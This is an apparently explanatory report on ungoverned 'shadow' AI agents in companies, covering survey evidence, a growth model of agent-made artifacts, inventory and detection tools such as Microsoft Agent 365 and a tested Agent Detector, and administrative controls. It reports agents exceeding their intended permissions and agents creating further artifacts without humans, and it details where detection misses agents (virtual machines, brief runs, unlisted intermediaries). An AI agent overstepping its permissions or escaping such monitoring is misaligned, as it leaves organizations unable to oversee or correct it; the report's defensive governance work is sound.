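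Some of the publicity overstates the data. In the Zenity survey, 53% of respondents said their agents had exceeded their intended permissions, and 8% said their agents never had. Zenity's chief executive called such violations "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", which counts everyone who didn't answer "never" as having a routine problem.

### The Australian interviews

The CSIRO researchers interviewed executives, senior managers and other leaders in communications, energy, and water and sewerage. The 45- to 60-minute interviews covered what informal AI use participants had seen or suspected, what risks it posed and how their organizations controlled it. The researchers transcribed the interviews and sorted the answers into themes.

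Participants at 26 of the 27 organizations described unapproved AI use as common. One participant estimated that 80% or 90% of people did it. The remaining organization reported none, which it credited to blocking unapproved tools early. Staff mostly used public chatbots to draft documents, look up regulations and get help with code.

No participant reported an unapproved agent. One said, "I don't believe we have any shadow agentic AI," and another said that staff were only chatting and that no one was building agents in secret. The incidents participants described mainly involved employees uploading company material to chatbots, and several considered the harm minor.

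The study presents shadow AI as a serious threat to infrastructure, so the researchers had no obvious reason to play down agents. That makes the finding more credible as a record of what the participants said, though it is weaker evidence that their organizations had no such agents.

### Why the results differ

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If the 27 organizations were a random sample and their leaders knew about every unapproved agent, finding none would mean, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 11% of such organizations had one. That is far below the 82% in the Token survey. But the sample was not random, and the leaders probably didn't know about every unapproved agent.

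The sector may explain part of the gap. Infrastructure operators face strict regulation and adopt AI slowly, and some in the study had switched off agent features. The samples also differ in the type and size of organization. Fifteen of the 27 organizations in the study were public-sector or not-for-profit, while Microsoft's survey excluded government and non-profit organizations. Thirteen had 1,000 employees or fewer, while WitnessAI surveyed only organizations with 1,000 or more.

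Still, employees at these organizations used public chatbots despite strict regulation. Australians also don't seem unusually likely to follow workplace AI rules. In Okta's survey, nearly 60% of the Australian workers had used unapproved AI tools, compared with 52% of workers overall, although Australians made up only 12% of the respondents. Sector differences could explain the absence of agents only if agents were much harder to obtain or build than chatbots.

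Differing definitions probably explain more. When the Australian leaders talked about agents, they mentioned autonomous systems and developer products such as CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents. Okta's survey asked executives about autonomous agents and gave Microsoft Copilot as an example. The Cloud Security Alliance acknowledged that the answers to another survey, conducted with the identity company Strata, reflected confusion about what counts as an autonomous agent.

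A few participants in the CSIRO study described staff who had built their own retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, which look up relevant documents and pass them to a model before it answers. The researchers did not class these as agents. In the Token survey, custom tools and assistants on AI platforms were among the most common places where organizations had found unknown agents. A home-made document assistant might therefore count as an agent in the Token survey but not in the CSIRO study.

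The word "unapproved" causes a similar problem. The coordinator's leave agent breaks no rule, so a leader asked about shadow AI might truthfully leave it out. Microsoft's telemetry would include it, and an executive answering WitnessAI would have to admit it was missing from the inventory. One CSIRO participant, speaking about AI use in general, described employees using approved technology, with data they were allowed to see, in ways nobody had assessed. The leave agent fits that description well.

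Vendors' interests can affect survey results even when the data are accurate. A sponsor can choose a question that almost any large company will answer yes to, such as whether it has found at least one unknown agent, and can put the most alarming result in the headline. Token and Zenity both helped write their questionnaires. But commercial interest can't account for the telemetry from Microsoft and Netskope, which recorded agents that people were using. Commercial interest is a better reason to distrust claims about how many agents are uncontrolled than to doubt that such agents exist.

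The most serious problem is that almost all these studies asked leaders about things they may not see. The CSIRO researchers acknowledge that their interviews may underrepresent what frontline staff do. One participant said that the organization learned about home-made RAG systems only when the makers wanted to share them, so an agent that was never shared would have stayed unknown.

The leaders who participated had better evidence about chatbots than about agents. Many of their organizations monitored visits to public AI services and uploads of company data, so they could see an employee pasting a spreadsheet into ChatGPT. The same monitoring might not detect an agent that an employee had built inside the company's Microsoft tenant. The leaders' confidence about chatbots is therefore weak evidence that they would have known about agents.

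Seniority may make this worse. In WitnessAI's survey, 68% of top executives were fully confident in their visibility into AI tools, models and agents, compared with 46% of vice presidents, who are closer to the work. AvePoint's survey found that 21.1% of organizations couldn't tell whether employees were using unapproved agents. Some of the rest, who presumably thought they could tell, may have been wrong.

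Leaders with poor visibility could underestimate how common ungoverned agents are, as perhaps in Australia, or overestimate it, as perhaps in Microsoft's 29%. More interviews with executives won't show whether their estimates are too low or too high, so a study would have to compare an organization's inventory with the agents that actually exist in its accounts and on its computers, and then check each agent's owner and permissions.

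### A model of how agents could multiply

The surveys describe one moment, but the number of agents may be changing quickly. Canale and Soulis use a simple model to show what the growth would depend on. It counts unapproved artifacts, which are the scripts, automations, MCP servers and other things that agents leave behind, including other agents.

Next month's stock of artifacts is:

**Xₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ + σφ)Xₜ + ρAₜ**

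| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Xₜ | The number of unapproved artifacts in month t |
| Aₜ | The number of employees using an unapproved agent that month |
| ρ (rho) | The number of artifacts each of those employees creates per month with an agent |
| δ (delta) | The share of existing artifacts that disappear each month, because the organization removes them or people abandon them |
| φ (phi) | The share of existing artifacts that can create further artifacts |
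| σ (sigma) | The number of new artifacts that each of those creates per month without a human |

The product σφ is the number of new artifacts per existing artifact each month. For example, it would be 0.10 if a fifth of artifacts could create others and each artifact in that fifth made one every two months.

If all 1,000 employees of a company use unapproved agents and each creates an average of 0.5 artifacts a month (ρ = 0.5), together they create 500 a month. If the company already has 10,000 artifacts and each produces an average of 0.10 more a month (σφ = 0.10), those artifacts add another 1,000.

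If the company retires 5% of its artifacts a month, it removes 500, but the stock still grows by a net 500, or 5%, not counting the 500 that employees add. At that rate, the stock would double in a little over 14 months even if employees stopped creating anything. The growth is exponential because a larger stock produces more new artifacts.

If the company instead retires 15% a month, it removes 1,500 artifacts. That equals the 1,000 that existing artifacts produce plus the 500 that employees create, so the stock stays at 10,000, or 10 per employee. A stock of any other size would move toward that level. In general, once everyone uses an agent, the stock settles at ρ ÷ (δ − σφ) artifacts per employee, which here is 0.5 ÷ 0.05 = 10.

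The stock of artifacts stops growing only if δ is larger than σφ, and it still ends up large if the difference is small. Retiring 12% of artifacts a month would leave 25 per employee, and retiring 20% would leave five. Canale and Soulis compare their result of 10 per employee with a version of the model for older shadow IT, in which tools don't create other tools and the stock settles at one per employee. Removal in their example is fast enough to prevent runaway growth, but the company still ends up with ten times as many artifacts as before agents.

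Canale and Soulis chose all these values to illustrate how the model behaves and did not fit them to data. They don't claim that any organization has reached the point of exponential growth, and nobody is known to have measured σ. The model also leaves out limits that a real company would hit, such as its computing budget, its employees' attention and the number of tasks worth automating.

There is slightly more evidence about δ, but no measured rate. In the Token survey, only 21% of organizations had a formal process for retiring agents, and 19% were highly confident that they retired them fully. This suggests that deliberate removal is slow at many organizations, but people may abandon agents quickly, as they do with many small experiments.

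To tell whether agents were creating other agents, a company would need to know who or what had made each artifact, because a count alone would not be enough. Even if agents created no other agents (σ = 0) and the company retired 5% of artifacts a month, employees who each created 0.5 artifacts a month would eventually bring the stock to 10 per employee.

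## How organizations find and list their agents

A useful inventory entry lets someone who has never seen an agent decide whether it should keep running, and stop it if it shouldn't. If the human resources coordinator left, a successor would need to know roughly the following about the leave agent:

| Field | Entry for the leave agent | Who or what can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The coordinator | The builder's records name the maker; a person has to confirm that the maker is still responsible |
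| Purpose | Answers questions about parental leave and enters leave dates | The coordinator |
| Data it reaches | Leave policies; personnel system, including the right to change records | The agent's settings |
| Credentials | Each user's own, or the coordinator's | The agent's settings |
| Users | Everyone in the company | The sharing settings |
| Last use | A date | Usage records |
| Off switch | Who can stop it, and what colleagues should do instead | An administrator and the coordinator |

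Software can fill in most of these fields, but it can fill in the purpose only by copying the coordinator's description. That description may date from before the agent could write to the personnel system.

A reviewer also has to read some fields together, especially the users and the credentials.

"Last use" can be unreliable. On a computer that Canale and Soulis examined, the background services of two desktop AI apps counted as active, although those services run whether or not anyone uses the apps.

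### Where the evidence comes from

Agents on the employer's own platforms are the easiest to find, because a platform has to store the agents it runs. Power Platform administrators have an inventory of the agents, apps and workflows in all of a tenant's environments, but it covers only that platform. A company whose staff also build agents in ChatGPT and Salesforce must check several lists, and none of them includes the insurance analyst's script. Researchers have also found platform audit logs incomplete, as Knowles (2026) reports in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*.

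Administrators can check the inventory against sign-in logs. Knowles explains that they can search the logs for Copilot Studio's application ID to get a list of the people who have opened it. Some of them will only have looked around, but it is worth asking anyone on the list who has no agent in the inventory whether they built one.

Records of permission grants cover some agents outside the company's platforms, such as the purchasing clerk's personal dot. The records could show that the dot had access to the work mailbox, but not whether the clerk used that access to ask an occasional question or to email suppliers every morning.

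Network traffic can reveal which AI services employees' computers contact. Many companies route web traffic through a gateway that compares each destination with a catalog of known services. Microsoft's catalog has more than 31,000 applications, according to Canale and Soulis, and Microsoft's product can't discover any that aren't listed. A gateway also can't distinguish an approved program from an unapproved script if both contact the same model provider. It may miss laptops outside the office, and a model that runs on the laptop itself produces no internet traffic.

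Microsoft's newer form of network discovery, still in preview, traces traffic to a user, a device and a program. For agents on employees' computers, it requires Microsoft's network software on each machine and TLS inspection, which decrypts traffic to examine it.

This tool labels each agent "managed" or "shadow" depending on whether it is registered with Microsoft Entra Agent ID. Microsoft describes managed agents as registered and sanctioned by the organization, but new Copilot Studio agents now get an Entra identity automatically. If the coordinator built the leave agent today, it would presumably count as managed from the start, even though nobody had reviewed it.

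Security software can also search the computers themselves. Microsoft Defender for Endpoint looks for more than 20 products, including Claude Code, ChatGPT Desktop, Cursor and the personal agent OpenClaw, as well as the MCP servers set up for them. The documentation covers only Windows, but a Microsoft announcement of the feature also includes macOS.

Defender counts each combination of user, device and type of agent as one agent. An employee who runs Claude Code in 15 project folders therefore gets a single entry. If those folders hold instructions for 15 different jobs, the inventory shows which product the employee uses but not what the 15 agents are for. Intune, Microsoft's service for managing company devices, adds the publisher, the install location and whether the agent is available to one user or everyone who uses the computer, according to *Microsoft Intune Adds Local AI Agent Inventory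 for Better AI Visibility*.

Spending records mainly reveal agents that cost extra. They would show the sales manager's Copilot licence, and they might reveal a home-made script if its maker expensed the model provider's bill. The leave agent ran on a licence the company already paid for, so it may not have appeared separately in the accounts.

The remaining method is to ask staff, who are a better source than any log on what an agent is for. Not all will answer honestly. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 study of 48,000 people worldwide in which 61% of employees had avoided revealing when they used AI. In that study, 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, so people may be more open with researchers than with their managers.

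The wording matters too, because asking about unapproved AI would not turn up the leave agent. An employer would learn more by asking people whether they have set up anything that answers messages or changes records for them, and by promising not to punish those who say yes.

The three invented agents show how much the methods differ.

| Evidence | Leave agent in Copilot Studio | Analyst's script on a company laptop | Clerk's personal dot |
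|---|---|---|---|
| Builder platform's records | The agent and its settings | Nothing | Nothing that the employer can open |
| Sign-in and permission logs | The coordinator's visits to the builder | Nothing, unless the script signs in to a company system | Access to the work mailbox |
| Network traffic | The agent's traffic, if the company has connected Copilot Studio to its network inspection | Contact with a model provider, if the laptop's traffic passes through inspection | The clerk's visits to ChatGPT, but not the dot's work in OpenAI's cloud |
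| Scan of the computer | Nothing | The script, if the scan looks beyond product names and catches it running | Nothing about the dot's work |
| Spending records | Only the existing Copilot licence | Nothing, because the account is private | The subscription, if the clerk claims it back |
| Asking staff | Its purpose, if the question covers permitted agents | Its purpose, if the analyst admits to it | Its purpose, if the clerk mentions it |

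### Microsoft's inventories

Microsoft leaves agent building on by default, but customers have to turn on Defender's inventory of Copilot Studio agents. According to Microsoft's *Discover and protect your Copilot Studio AI Agents (Preview)*, a customer needs either an Agent 365 licence or licences for both Copilot Studio and Defender for Cloud Apps, a security product that monitors cloud software. The customer must also opt in to preview features in two parts of Defender. An administrator then has to turn on a setting in Defender, and a Power Platform administrator has to turn on another in a separate portal. If the two administrators work in different departments, the inventory depends on their cooperation.

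After that, Defender automatically lists all custom Copilot Studio agents in the tenant. Security staff can search the list by how users sign in, which tools an agent has and which sources it draws on. Microsoft's combined inventory, also in preview, shows cloud agents and agents from employees' computers on separate tabs of the same page.

These searches can find risks that a list of names would not show. For example, *What's New in Agent 365*, a Microsoft post (Pozin and Baroudi, 2026), says security staff can search for agents whose MCP tools use maker credentials. That search should find the help desk agent if that agent uses its maker's rights.

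Agent 365, Microsoft's broader product for listing and controlling agents, became generally available on May 1, 2026. According to Microsoft's *Choose an ecosystem partner for agent security and governance*, it costs $15 per user per month or comes with the Microsoft 365 E7 plan. Each licence covers one person who manages or sponsors agents or has agents work on their behalf. At the $15 rate, a company with 1,000 such people would pay $180,000 a year.

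Its central list, the registry, can hold an agent's owner, description, platform, permissions, data access, tools and usage. Pozin and Baroudi note in a footnote that the details vary with the platform and with how someone built and registered the agent, so some entries contain only a few fields. The dashboard also prompts administrators to assign owners to unclaimed agents, so an agent can be in the registry without an owner.

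Coverage of employees' computers has grown since the launch. In May, customers in Microsoft's Frontier preview program could use Agent 365 to find OpenClaw on Windows devices, and Microsoft planned to add Claude Code and GitHub's command-line agent. In July, Microsoft began listing agents from employees' computers in the registry, according to Smith's *Agent 365 Enhanced With Granular Controls for AI Agents Running Locally* (2026). Intune's part of this was still in preview in November, according to Burgerhout's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026).

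Customers have found it hard to tell which licence they need. In May, one noted that, according to the documentation, viewing agents found on computers required a Microsoft 365 E3 licence, and asked whether a smaller business plan plus Agent 365 would be enough. A Microsoft employee replied that the E5 plan provides discovery and basic controls, while Agent 365 adds risk-based controls.

Agent 365 also launched with preview links to Amazon's and Google's clouds. Once an administrator connects one of these platforms, the registry automatically imports that platform's agents. Microsoft also extends Entra identities to other vendors' agents on 11 platforms, although the available features vary.

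Someone has to grant access on the outside platform as well as in Agent 365, so these links reach only accounts the IT department knows about. If a marketing team opened its own Amazon account with a company credit card, its agents would not appear in the registry until someone linked the account. The consultancy Reply lists other gaps, including agents on personal devices that never connect to a company-managed network.

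Microsoft reported in November that organizations had registered more than 50 million agents since the launch. The registry also accepts agents built by Microsoft and its partners, so the number of self-built ones must be smaller. Microsoft doesn't say how many of the 50 million have a current owner or have been through a permissions review.

Microsoft also has a commercial reason to stress how much customers need such a list. It includes an agent builder in its Copilot licence but charges separately for much of the observability tooling. In an account of its own rollout, Microsoft says that self-service agent creation at scale "necessitates enterprise observability and governance," which is a sensible position.

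Other companies, including Zenity, sell comparable tools. PointGuard AI's *Discover AI Agents at the Endpoint* advertises a search of company computers for agents, models, coding tools, browsers and programming frameworks. A more detailed public test covers a free tool designed to find agents that have no product name.

### Testing whether a scan can find home-made agents

Canale and Soulis wrote Agent Detector, an open-source program for Windows, and tested it on one laptop with 12 synthetic agents. These were short scripts in three programming languages that left the traces of an agent without doing an agent's work. Most of them contacted a real AI service every five seconds and sent harmless commands to a shell, the part of an operating system that runs typed commands. They used invalid keys, so no model answered.

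The test also included three AI components that were not agents, such as an MCP server running alone. The other nine programs were harmless workloads. Five were ordinary developer tasks, such as downloading and building software. One was a loop of routine commands that had inherited an AI-related setting. The last three were "behavioural twins", which ran the same scripts as three of the agents but contacted services unrelated to AI, such as a public index of Python packages.

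Canale and Soulis compared Agent Detector with a search for known product names and with two rules based on behaviour. The narrower rule flagged an interpreter, a program that runs scripts, if it had a secure internet connection and had started a shell. The broader rule flagged any program that met both conditions. Canale and Soulis ran every test five times with an ordinary user's rights and counted a program as detected if the method flagged it in most runs.

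| Method | Agents found (of 12) | Harmless programs flagged (of 9) | AI components found (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known product names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour of interpreters | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Behaviour of any program | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 3 |

The search for product names found nothing because the scripts contained none. Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and a routine software package installation, so four of the narrower rule's 13 alarms on these agents and harmless programs were false. On the same laptop, the broader rule also flagged a code editor and Windows' own desktop program.

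Any rule that looks only at behaviour has to treat a twin like its agent. Canale and Soulis describe the traces of a program *p* as a pair:

**x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))**

Here β (beta) stands for what the program does, such as starting a shell or opening a connection every five seconds, and ι (iota) stands for names, including those of the software and the services it contacts. An agent *a* and its twin *b* have the same β but different ι. If a detector *f* uses only β, then *f(a) = f(b)*, so it either flags both or misses both.

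The argument is correct, but it depends on what the detector measures. A model's answer streams in small pieces, and an agent may run a command right after the answer ends. A rule that measured this timing might separate agents from ordinary automation. Canale and Soulis tested only the two simpler rules.

Agent Detector works better on twins, which start shells but don't contact AI services, because it also checks domain names. When a program looks up the internet address of an AI service, Windows temporarily stores the name and address in the DNS cache. Agent Detector matches open connections against that cache and a catalog of 184 entries for AI services. A program that has contacted an AI service and started a shell is probably an agent.

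Anthropic publishes a range of addresses reserved for its service, so Agent Detector can identify a connection to it without the DNS cache. OpenAI and three other services in the test share addresses with unrelated websites, so Agent Detector can identify connections to these services only while their names are still in the cache. It must also detect a shell before it treats the program as more than a weak lead.

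These records expired within five minutes in the tests, and some of OpenAI's expired in less than one. Agent Detector scans once an hour in production, so it will usually miss an agent that opens one connection to such a service and keeps it open. The main test was more favourable because the scans ran within about half a minute of each agent's start.

Agent Detector also had trouble detecting an intermittent agent, which called Anthropic's service every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds after each call. In 40 scans at random intervals over about seven minutes, it found the agent 15 times (38%, 95% confidence interval 23% to 54%).

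A scan that finds an agent about one time in three may be good enough if the agent works all day. If each hourly scan had an independent 38% chance of finding it, eight scans would all miss it only about 2% of the time. This calculation doesn't apply to an agent that runs for a few seconds and stops. Canale and Soulis tested one that ran for five seconds, and every method missed it because the scans ran after it had finished. If the analyst's script runs only briefly each morning, an hourly scan would probably miss it too.

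Agent Detector missed two other agents in separate tests. One ran inside a virtual Linux system on the laptop, where none of the methods could detect it. The other reached its model through an intermediary that was not in the catalog, and the computer's settings didn't show what the connection was for. The behavioural rules flagged that agent but couldn't distinguish it from a lookalike.

The 12 out of 12 result makes Agent Detector look better than it is. An earlier version flagged the harmless loop with the AI-related setting, and the next version missed all four agents that contacted services with shared addresses. Canale and Soulis corrected both faults and reran the same tests, so the results for those five programs no longer show how the detector would handle new ones.

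Two of the 12 agents were found in only three of the five runs. In repeat tests with administrator rights, Agent Detector found 11 of the 12. With only 12 agents, even a perfect result is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74%, and the confidence intervals of the three working methods overlap.

In a test of real software on the same laptop, a commercial coding agent left evidence everywhere Agent Detector looked, including installed files, settings and a history folder, but a home-made Python agent left only its connection and its shell. Searching for products by name therefore works best on the agents an IT department is most likely to know about already.

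Continuous logging of programs and connections could catch agents that run between scans, but it produces much more data, and Canale and Soulis didn't test it. They propose a trial on employees' computers, which could also show how often Agent Detector raises false alarms outside a laboratory.

### What the search reveals about employees

A search for agents also collects information about people. If an hourly scan repeatedly finds an active coding agent on one laptop, the results show when its user works with that agent. Canale and Soulis acknowledge this about their own tool. Leaving employees' names out of the reports gives little protection, because a work laptop usually has one user.

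Some methods reveal far more than others. Agent Detector records the names of programs and services but not prompts, conversations or the contents of files. TLS inspection can expose the contents of an employee's web traffic, including private messages. Canale and Soulis cite one study that reconstructed 27% of AI assistants' responses from patterns in their encrypted traffic, without decrypting it.

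Records from cloud agents can be just as sensitive. Makers can no longer read transcripts by default, but Pozin and Baroudi describe a legal search tool that covers conversations with all agents, so an employer can still let its legal or compliance staff read them.

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, allows employers to monitor computers for security under certain conditions. According to Canale and Soulis, a private company would normally rely on its legitimate interest in protecting its systems. It should not rely on consent, since few employees feel free to refuse. It must tell employees about the monitoring and collect only the data it needs. Canale and Soulis advise any organization that scans every laptop hourly to assume it needs a formal assessment of the effects on employees' rights.

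France adds stricter rules. Employers must tell employees before using a device to collect personal information about them. Companies with at least 50 employees must also consult their works council before they introduce staff monitoring.

Agent Detector shows employees a notice with the names of the tools it has found and a link to the company's AI policy. Employees have to tick a box to close it. By contrast, Microsoft's deployment guidance for its scans of employees' computers, which Canale and Soulis quote, says that "end users are not notified or affected." An employer that uses Microsoft's scans can still inform its staff by other means, and in the European Union it has to.

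A notice could help an employee who didn't know a policy existed. It might also become irritating, because it reappears after every scan in which Agent Detector finds an unapproved tool. It would never reach the coordinator, whose agent runs in Microsoft's cloud and breaks no rule.

### Why a list is not oversight

Listing an agent in an inventory satisfies only one of the four tests of a governed agent. The leave agent would still lack a permissions review if the company listed it. A register entry also did little for the bank whose marketing unit kept its own customer database. Canale and Soulis likewise call detection necessary but not sufficient.

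Without a list, a security team will struggle to decide which agents to review first. Suppose a company has 2,000 agents and a proper review of each takes half an hour. Reviewing them all would take 1,000 hours, which few security teams can spare. If the inventory shows that 60 agents can change records and either use maker credentials or are open to the whole company, the team can review those in 30 hours. A list with only names and creation dates would not identify those 60, so the details recorded for each agent matter more than the length of the list.

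The objection is more serious when nobody keeps the entries up to date. The coordinator could add a connector the day after a review, and the approval would describe an outdated version of the agent. Defender's agent table keeps snapshots of each agent's settings, so security staff could compare an agent's current tools with those it had at the last review, but somebody still has to make the comparison and decide whether the change matters.

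A list can also make executives too confident. If a dashboard labels the leave agent "managed" because it has an Entra identity, an executive could easily assume that someone has checked it. The registry fields that Pozin and Baroudi describe don't include a reviewer or a review date. An organization may have to add those fields itself to know which agents someone has checked.

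## What administrators can restrict, and whether restriction works

An administrator who finds the leave agent in an inventory can block it, but by then the whole company may depend on it. Controls applied earlier reduce that risk by limiting who can build an agent, what it can connect to and who can receive it. Nearly all of Microsoft's controls work only inside the tenant, so they can restrict the leave agent but not the insurance analyst's script or the purchasing clerk's personal dot.

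### Before anyone builds an agent

The bluntest option is to limit agents to chosen users or groups in the Microsoft 365 settings. Everyone else then loses access to all agents, including existing ones. If the company with the travel-expenses agent chose only 200 trained makers, its other 2,800 employees could no longer use that agent.

Makers who are routed to personal environments can still build and test agents, but they need a different environment to release them widely. Routing requires premium licences and doesn't move agents that are already in the default environment. Microsoft's *Agent Lifecycle Management and Governance leveraging FastTrack*, a presentation for customers, describes a stricter version in which makers can't share anything from their personal environments. For wider use, an administrator approves the environment and then the agent.

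### While an employee is building

Data policies limit which connectors an agent can use. In the strictest version Microsoft describes, an administrator blocks every connector that can be blocked and leaves makers only the few that can't be, such as Outlook email. The coordinator could still build an agent that answers questions about parental leave, but not one that writes to the personnel system. An administrator can also block all connectors that employees make themselves and then allow individual ones, such as a link to the company's list of holidays.

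Data policies can also affect tools that people already use. Microsoft warns administrators that refining a policy may accidentally break some apps, and advises them to put contact details in the error message so that users know whom to call. The same risk presumably applies to agents, now that Microsoft enforces these policies on them in every tenant.

In 2025, Microsoft announced a preview of a simpler control that lets administrators list the only connectors makers may use in a group of environments. It also let administrators require people to sign in with a company account for all conversations with agents. This requirement would have kept strangers from using the help desk agent. It would also shut out customers and job applicants, who have no company account, so a company with a public agent would need to keep it in an environment with different rules.

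Even with compulsory sign-in, the 4,960 employees without access to the customer table could read it through the help desk agent if the agent still used its maker's credentials. To prevent that, an administrator has to block maker credentials as well, which makes existing unattended agents fail. A sensible administrator would first find those agents in the inventory and give the useful ones their own access.

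### When a maker shares an agent

Administrators can cap how widely makers share agents from Copilot Studio. The caps are part of managed environments, a set of administrative features that requires premium licences. A cap limits the damage from a badly built agent, but the number of recipients is a poor measure of risk. An agent that lets ten people read salary data through a colleague's credentials may do more harm than one that shows a thousand people the canteen menu. A cap of ten also prevents a twelve-person team from sharing a harmless agent with all its members.

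The separate control on organization-wide links covers agents made in the simpler Agent Builder. Even with this control, a maker can still share an agent as a ZIP file for colleagues to upload to Teams, according to Collab365's *Microsoft gives tenant admins control over who can receive Copilot agents* (2026), a short summary of Microsoft's documentation.

A company can instead require approval before an agent's wide release. The maker builds the agent in a personal environment, and a reviewed copy moves to a production environment that more people can use. Of these controls, only this one can include a real permissions review, because a second person looks at each agent. It is also the slowest for employees, and its value depends on what the reviewer checks.

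Approving an agent can also add a licence cost. When administrators publish an agent to the catalog, they can apply a template of security policies to it, and Microsoft's default template automatically assigns an Agent 365 licence.

### After release

Since 2025, administrators have been able to block a Copilot Studio agent immediately. Users lose access without warning, but the administrator can investigate before doing anything permanent. Deletion is riskier. When Microsoft previewed deletion for agents made in the simpler builder, it noted that deleting an agent also removes any files associated with it.

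Expiry removes agents even if nobody has complained about them. One version deletes an agent after a period without use. Another, called attestation, requires the owner to confirm periodically that the agent is still needed and complies with the rules. Inactivity is easier to check, but it can lead to deleting an agent that is still needed, such as one for the annual stock count that may sit unused for eleven months. Attestation avoids this, but an owner with twenty agents may well confirm them all without checking them.

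| Control | Extra licence | Effect on existing agents | Effect on legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting agents to chosen users | None named | Everyone else loses access | Other staff can't use approved agents either |
| Routing to personal environments | Premium | None; they stay where they are | Makers need another environment for wide release |
| Data policies | None named for ordinary policies | Can break them | Some connectors are unavailable |
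| Compulsory sign-in | Premium for rules that cover groups of environments | Applies to all conversations | Outsiders can't use public agents |
| Blocking maker credentials | None named | Switches them to each user's credentials | Unattended agents fail |
| Caps on recipients | Premium | Not stated | Teams larger than the cap can't share an agent |
| Approval before wide release | Agent 365 if the default template applies | Updates to the catalog version need approval | Makers wait for a reviewer |
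| Blocking or deleting | None named | Immediate | Users lose the agent without warning |
| Expiry | Agent 365 or the company's own tools | Removes idle or orphaned agents | Seasonal agents may disappear |

### How Microsoft manages its own agents

Microsoft's IT department uses most of these controls on the company's own tenant and publishes accounts of the results. Those accounts also advertise Microsoft's products, but they are useful because few other companies have described their rules in such detail.

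Microsoft's own tenant had more than 100,000 agents when the company announced Agent 365 in November 2025. By August 2026 it had hundreds of thousands, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion*. At half an hour each, reviewing 100,000 agents would take 50,000 hours, or about 28 people working full time for a year. Instead of reviewing every agent, Microsoft applies rules based on the tool an employee used, what the agent can do and how many people will receive it.

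Under the rules in Microsoft's *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance*, the first version of the leave agent, which only answered questions, would need no review. The coordinator could share it by link, and the IT department would act only if somebody asked it to take the agent down. The coordinator could share the second version, which can change personnel records, with up to ten people, but putting it in the company catalog would require reviews of security, privacy, accessibility and responsible AI, plus a check specific to its environment.

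Microsoft's documents give different limits on sharing agents in personal environments. Slides from April 2026 describe these environments as having a single owner and "no sharing" (Microsoft, 2026), while the longer guide allows ten recipients. The rule may have changed, or it may differ between types of agent.

The slides also describe four levels of risk for agents. Microsoft approves green agents automatically and publishes yellow ones while they are still under review. Amber agents have to pass review first, and red ones need a special exception. The level depends partly on whether an agent can write data and whether it uses its maker's identity or the user's, but the slides don't explain how these factors are combined. The yellow level is a compromise, since employees may already rely on an agent when a reviewer finds a fault in it.

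All agents are supposed to have two owners, at least one a full-time employee. But the same slides exempt the simplest agents from enforced ownership, because taking one over would do little harm. Those agents also get no permissions review, so they are ungoverned by the four tests. Microsoft has decided to accept that, which is defensible if the agents can only read what their users are already allowed to see.

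When employees leave, Microsoft deletes their personal agents. This prevents orphaned agents but can remove something colleagues need. If the coordinator left, Microsoft would delete the leave agent unless a team had already taken it over. Team-owned agents last as long as someone keeps attesting to them. David Johnson, who works on the company's tenant rules, told Microsoft's in-house publication that the company prevents sprawl mostly because "we clean house regularly."

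Microsoft also uses stricter settings internally than the defaults it gives customers. Its IT department has turned on environment routing, which is off by default for customers. New apps from other companies are blocked until they pass certification and several approvals. Employees can't grant apps access to company data on their own, so a Microsoft purchasing clerk couldn't connect a work mailbox to a personal dot just by clicking "Allow". Microsoft's experience is therefore evidence for open building within tight limits, not for the default settings.

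Running this takes staff and custom software. According to the slides, a group of five part-time AI administrators later gained two full-time ones. Microsoft's IT department had built its own tools for much of the expiry process and planned to replace some of them with Agent 365. The slides listed the automatic rules for the simplest agents as "TBD" and noted "partial blind spots" in monitoring. In August, Microsoft told Redmond Channel Partner that it was still working out how to use Agent 365. One Microsoft manager found that the hardest part was getting the IT, security and business teams to meet weekly and make decisions from the same facts. The manager had expected it to be the technology.

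Microsoft says its guardrails prevent most violations before they happen, but it doesn't publish how many violations occurred, how many agents it blocked or whether any caused harm. Its example shows that a very large company can let nearly everyone build agents and still enforce rules on the riskier ones, but not that the rules reduce incidents. Microsoft's administrators can ask the product's developers for a missing feature, which few customers can do.

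### The case for starting closed and the case for starting open

Some administrators would turn agent building off and allow it on request. Administrators who objected to self-service purchasing in 2019 wanted a similar restriction on software sales. The main argument for turning agent building off is that few people will close a setting that starts open, which research on defaults makes plausible. Permissions are also harder to withdraw than to grant. Of the 27 shadow systems in the German and Swiss study, the widely used ones were the least likely to disappear. A company that closes its agent builder after two years has to decide what to do with the agents its employees now depend on.

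The other side would let people build from the start, within limits on data and sharing. Its advocates argue that employees who can't build at work will use personal accounts and devices, where their employer can't see what they do. They add that a request process works only if requests are answered quickly. Microsoft, which sells both the tools for building agents and the controls that limit them, takes this side. Its *Building trustworthy AI* argues that organizations struggle with agents because their governance models are out of date, not because the technology is unsafe.

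The two sides disagree mostly about what people do without outside pressure. One expects administrators to leave permissive defaults in place, while the other expects employees to work around restrictions. Both can be right, in which case a company must either allow agents that it could inspect but doesn't, or restrict them and have employees build agents where it can't inspect them.

How many employees would work around a closed builder probably depends on the agent. The clerk can move to a private dot fairly easily, because chasing suppliers takes little more than a mailbox. The coordinator can't rebuild the second leave agent in a private account, since it needs the company's connector to the personnel system and a way to reach every colleague. Agents with deep access to company systems are the hardest to move elsewhere, and a company has the most reason to restrict them. If a company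 closes its builder but still lets employees connect outside apps to their work accounts, employees can move simpler agents to private accounts, where the agents can still reach company data but administrators have less control over them.

### What Australian organizations reported

The leaders who took part in *From Frontier to Shadow AI* had tried blocking, monitoring and approved substitutes, though mainly against chatbots.

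Only one of the 27 organizations reported no unapproved AI use, and it had blocked such tools early in ChatGPT's rise. This is the study's best evidence for blocking tools from the start, but it comes from a single organization whose leaders couldn't see what staff did on their own phones. Another organization introduced a blanket ban only after providing an approved tool, and it was among the 26 that described unapproved use as common. A ban may work better before people have formed a habit, but two cases are too few to establish that.

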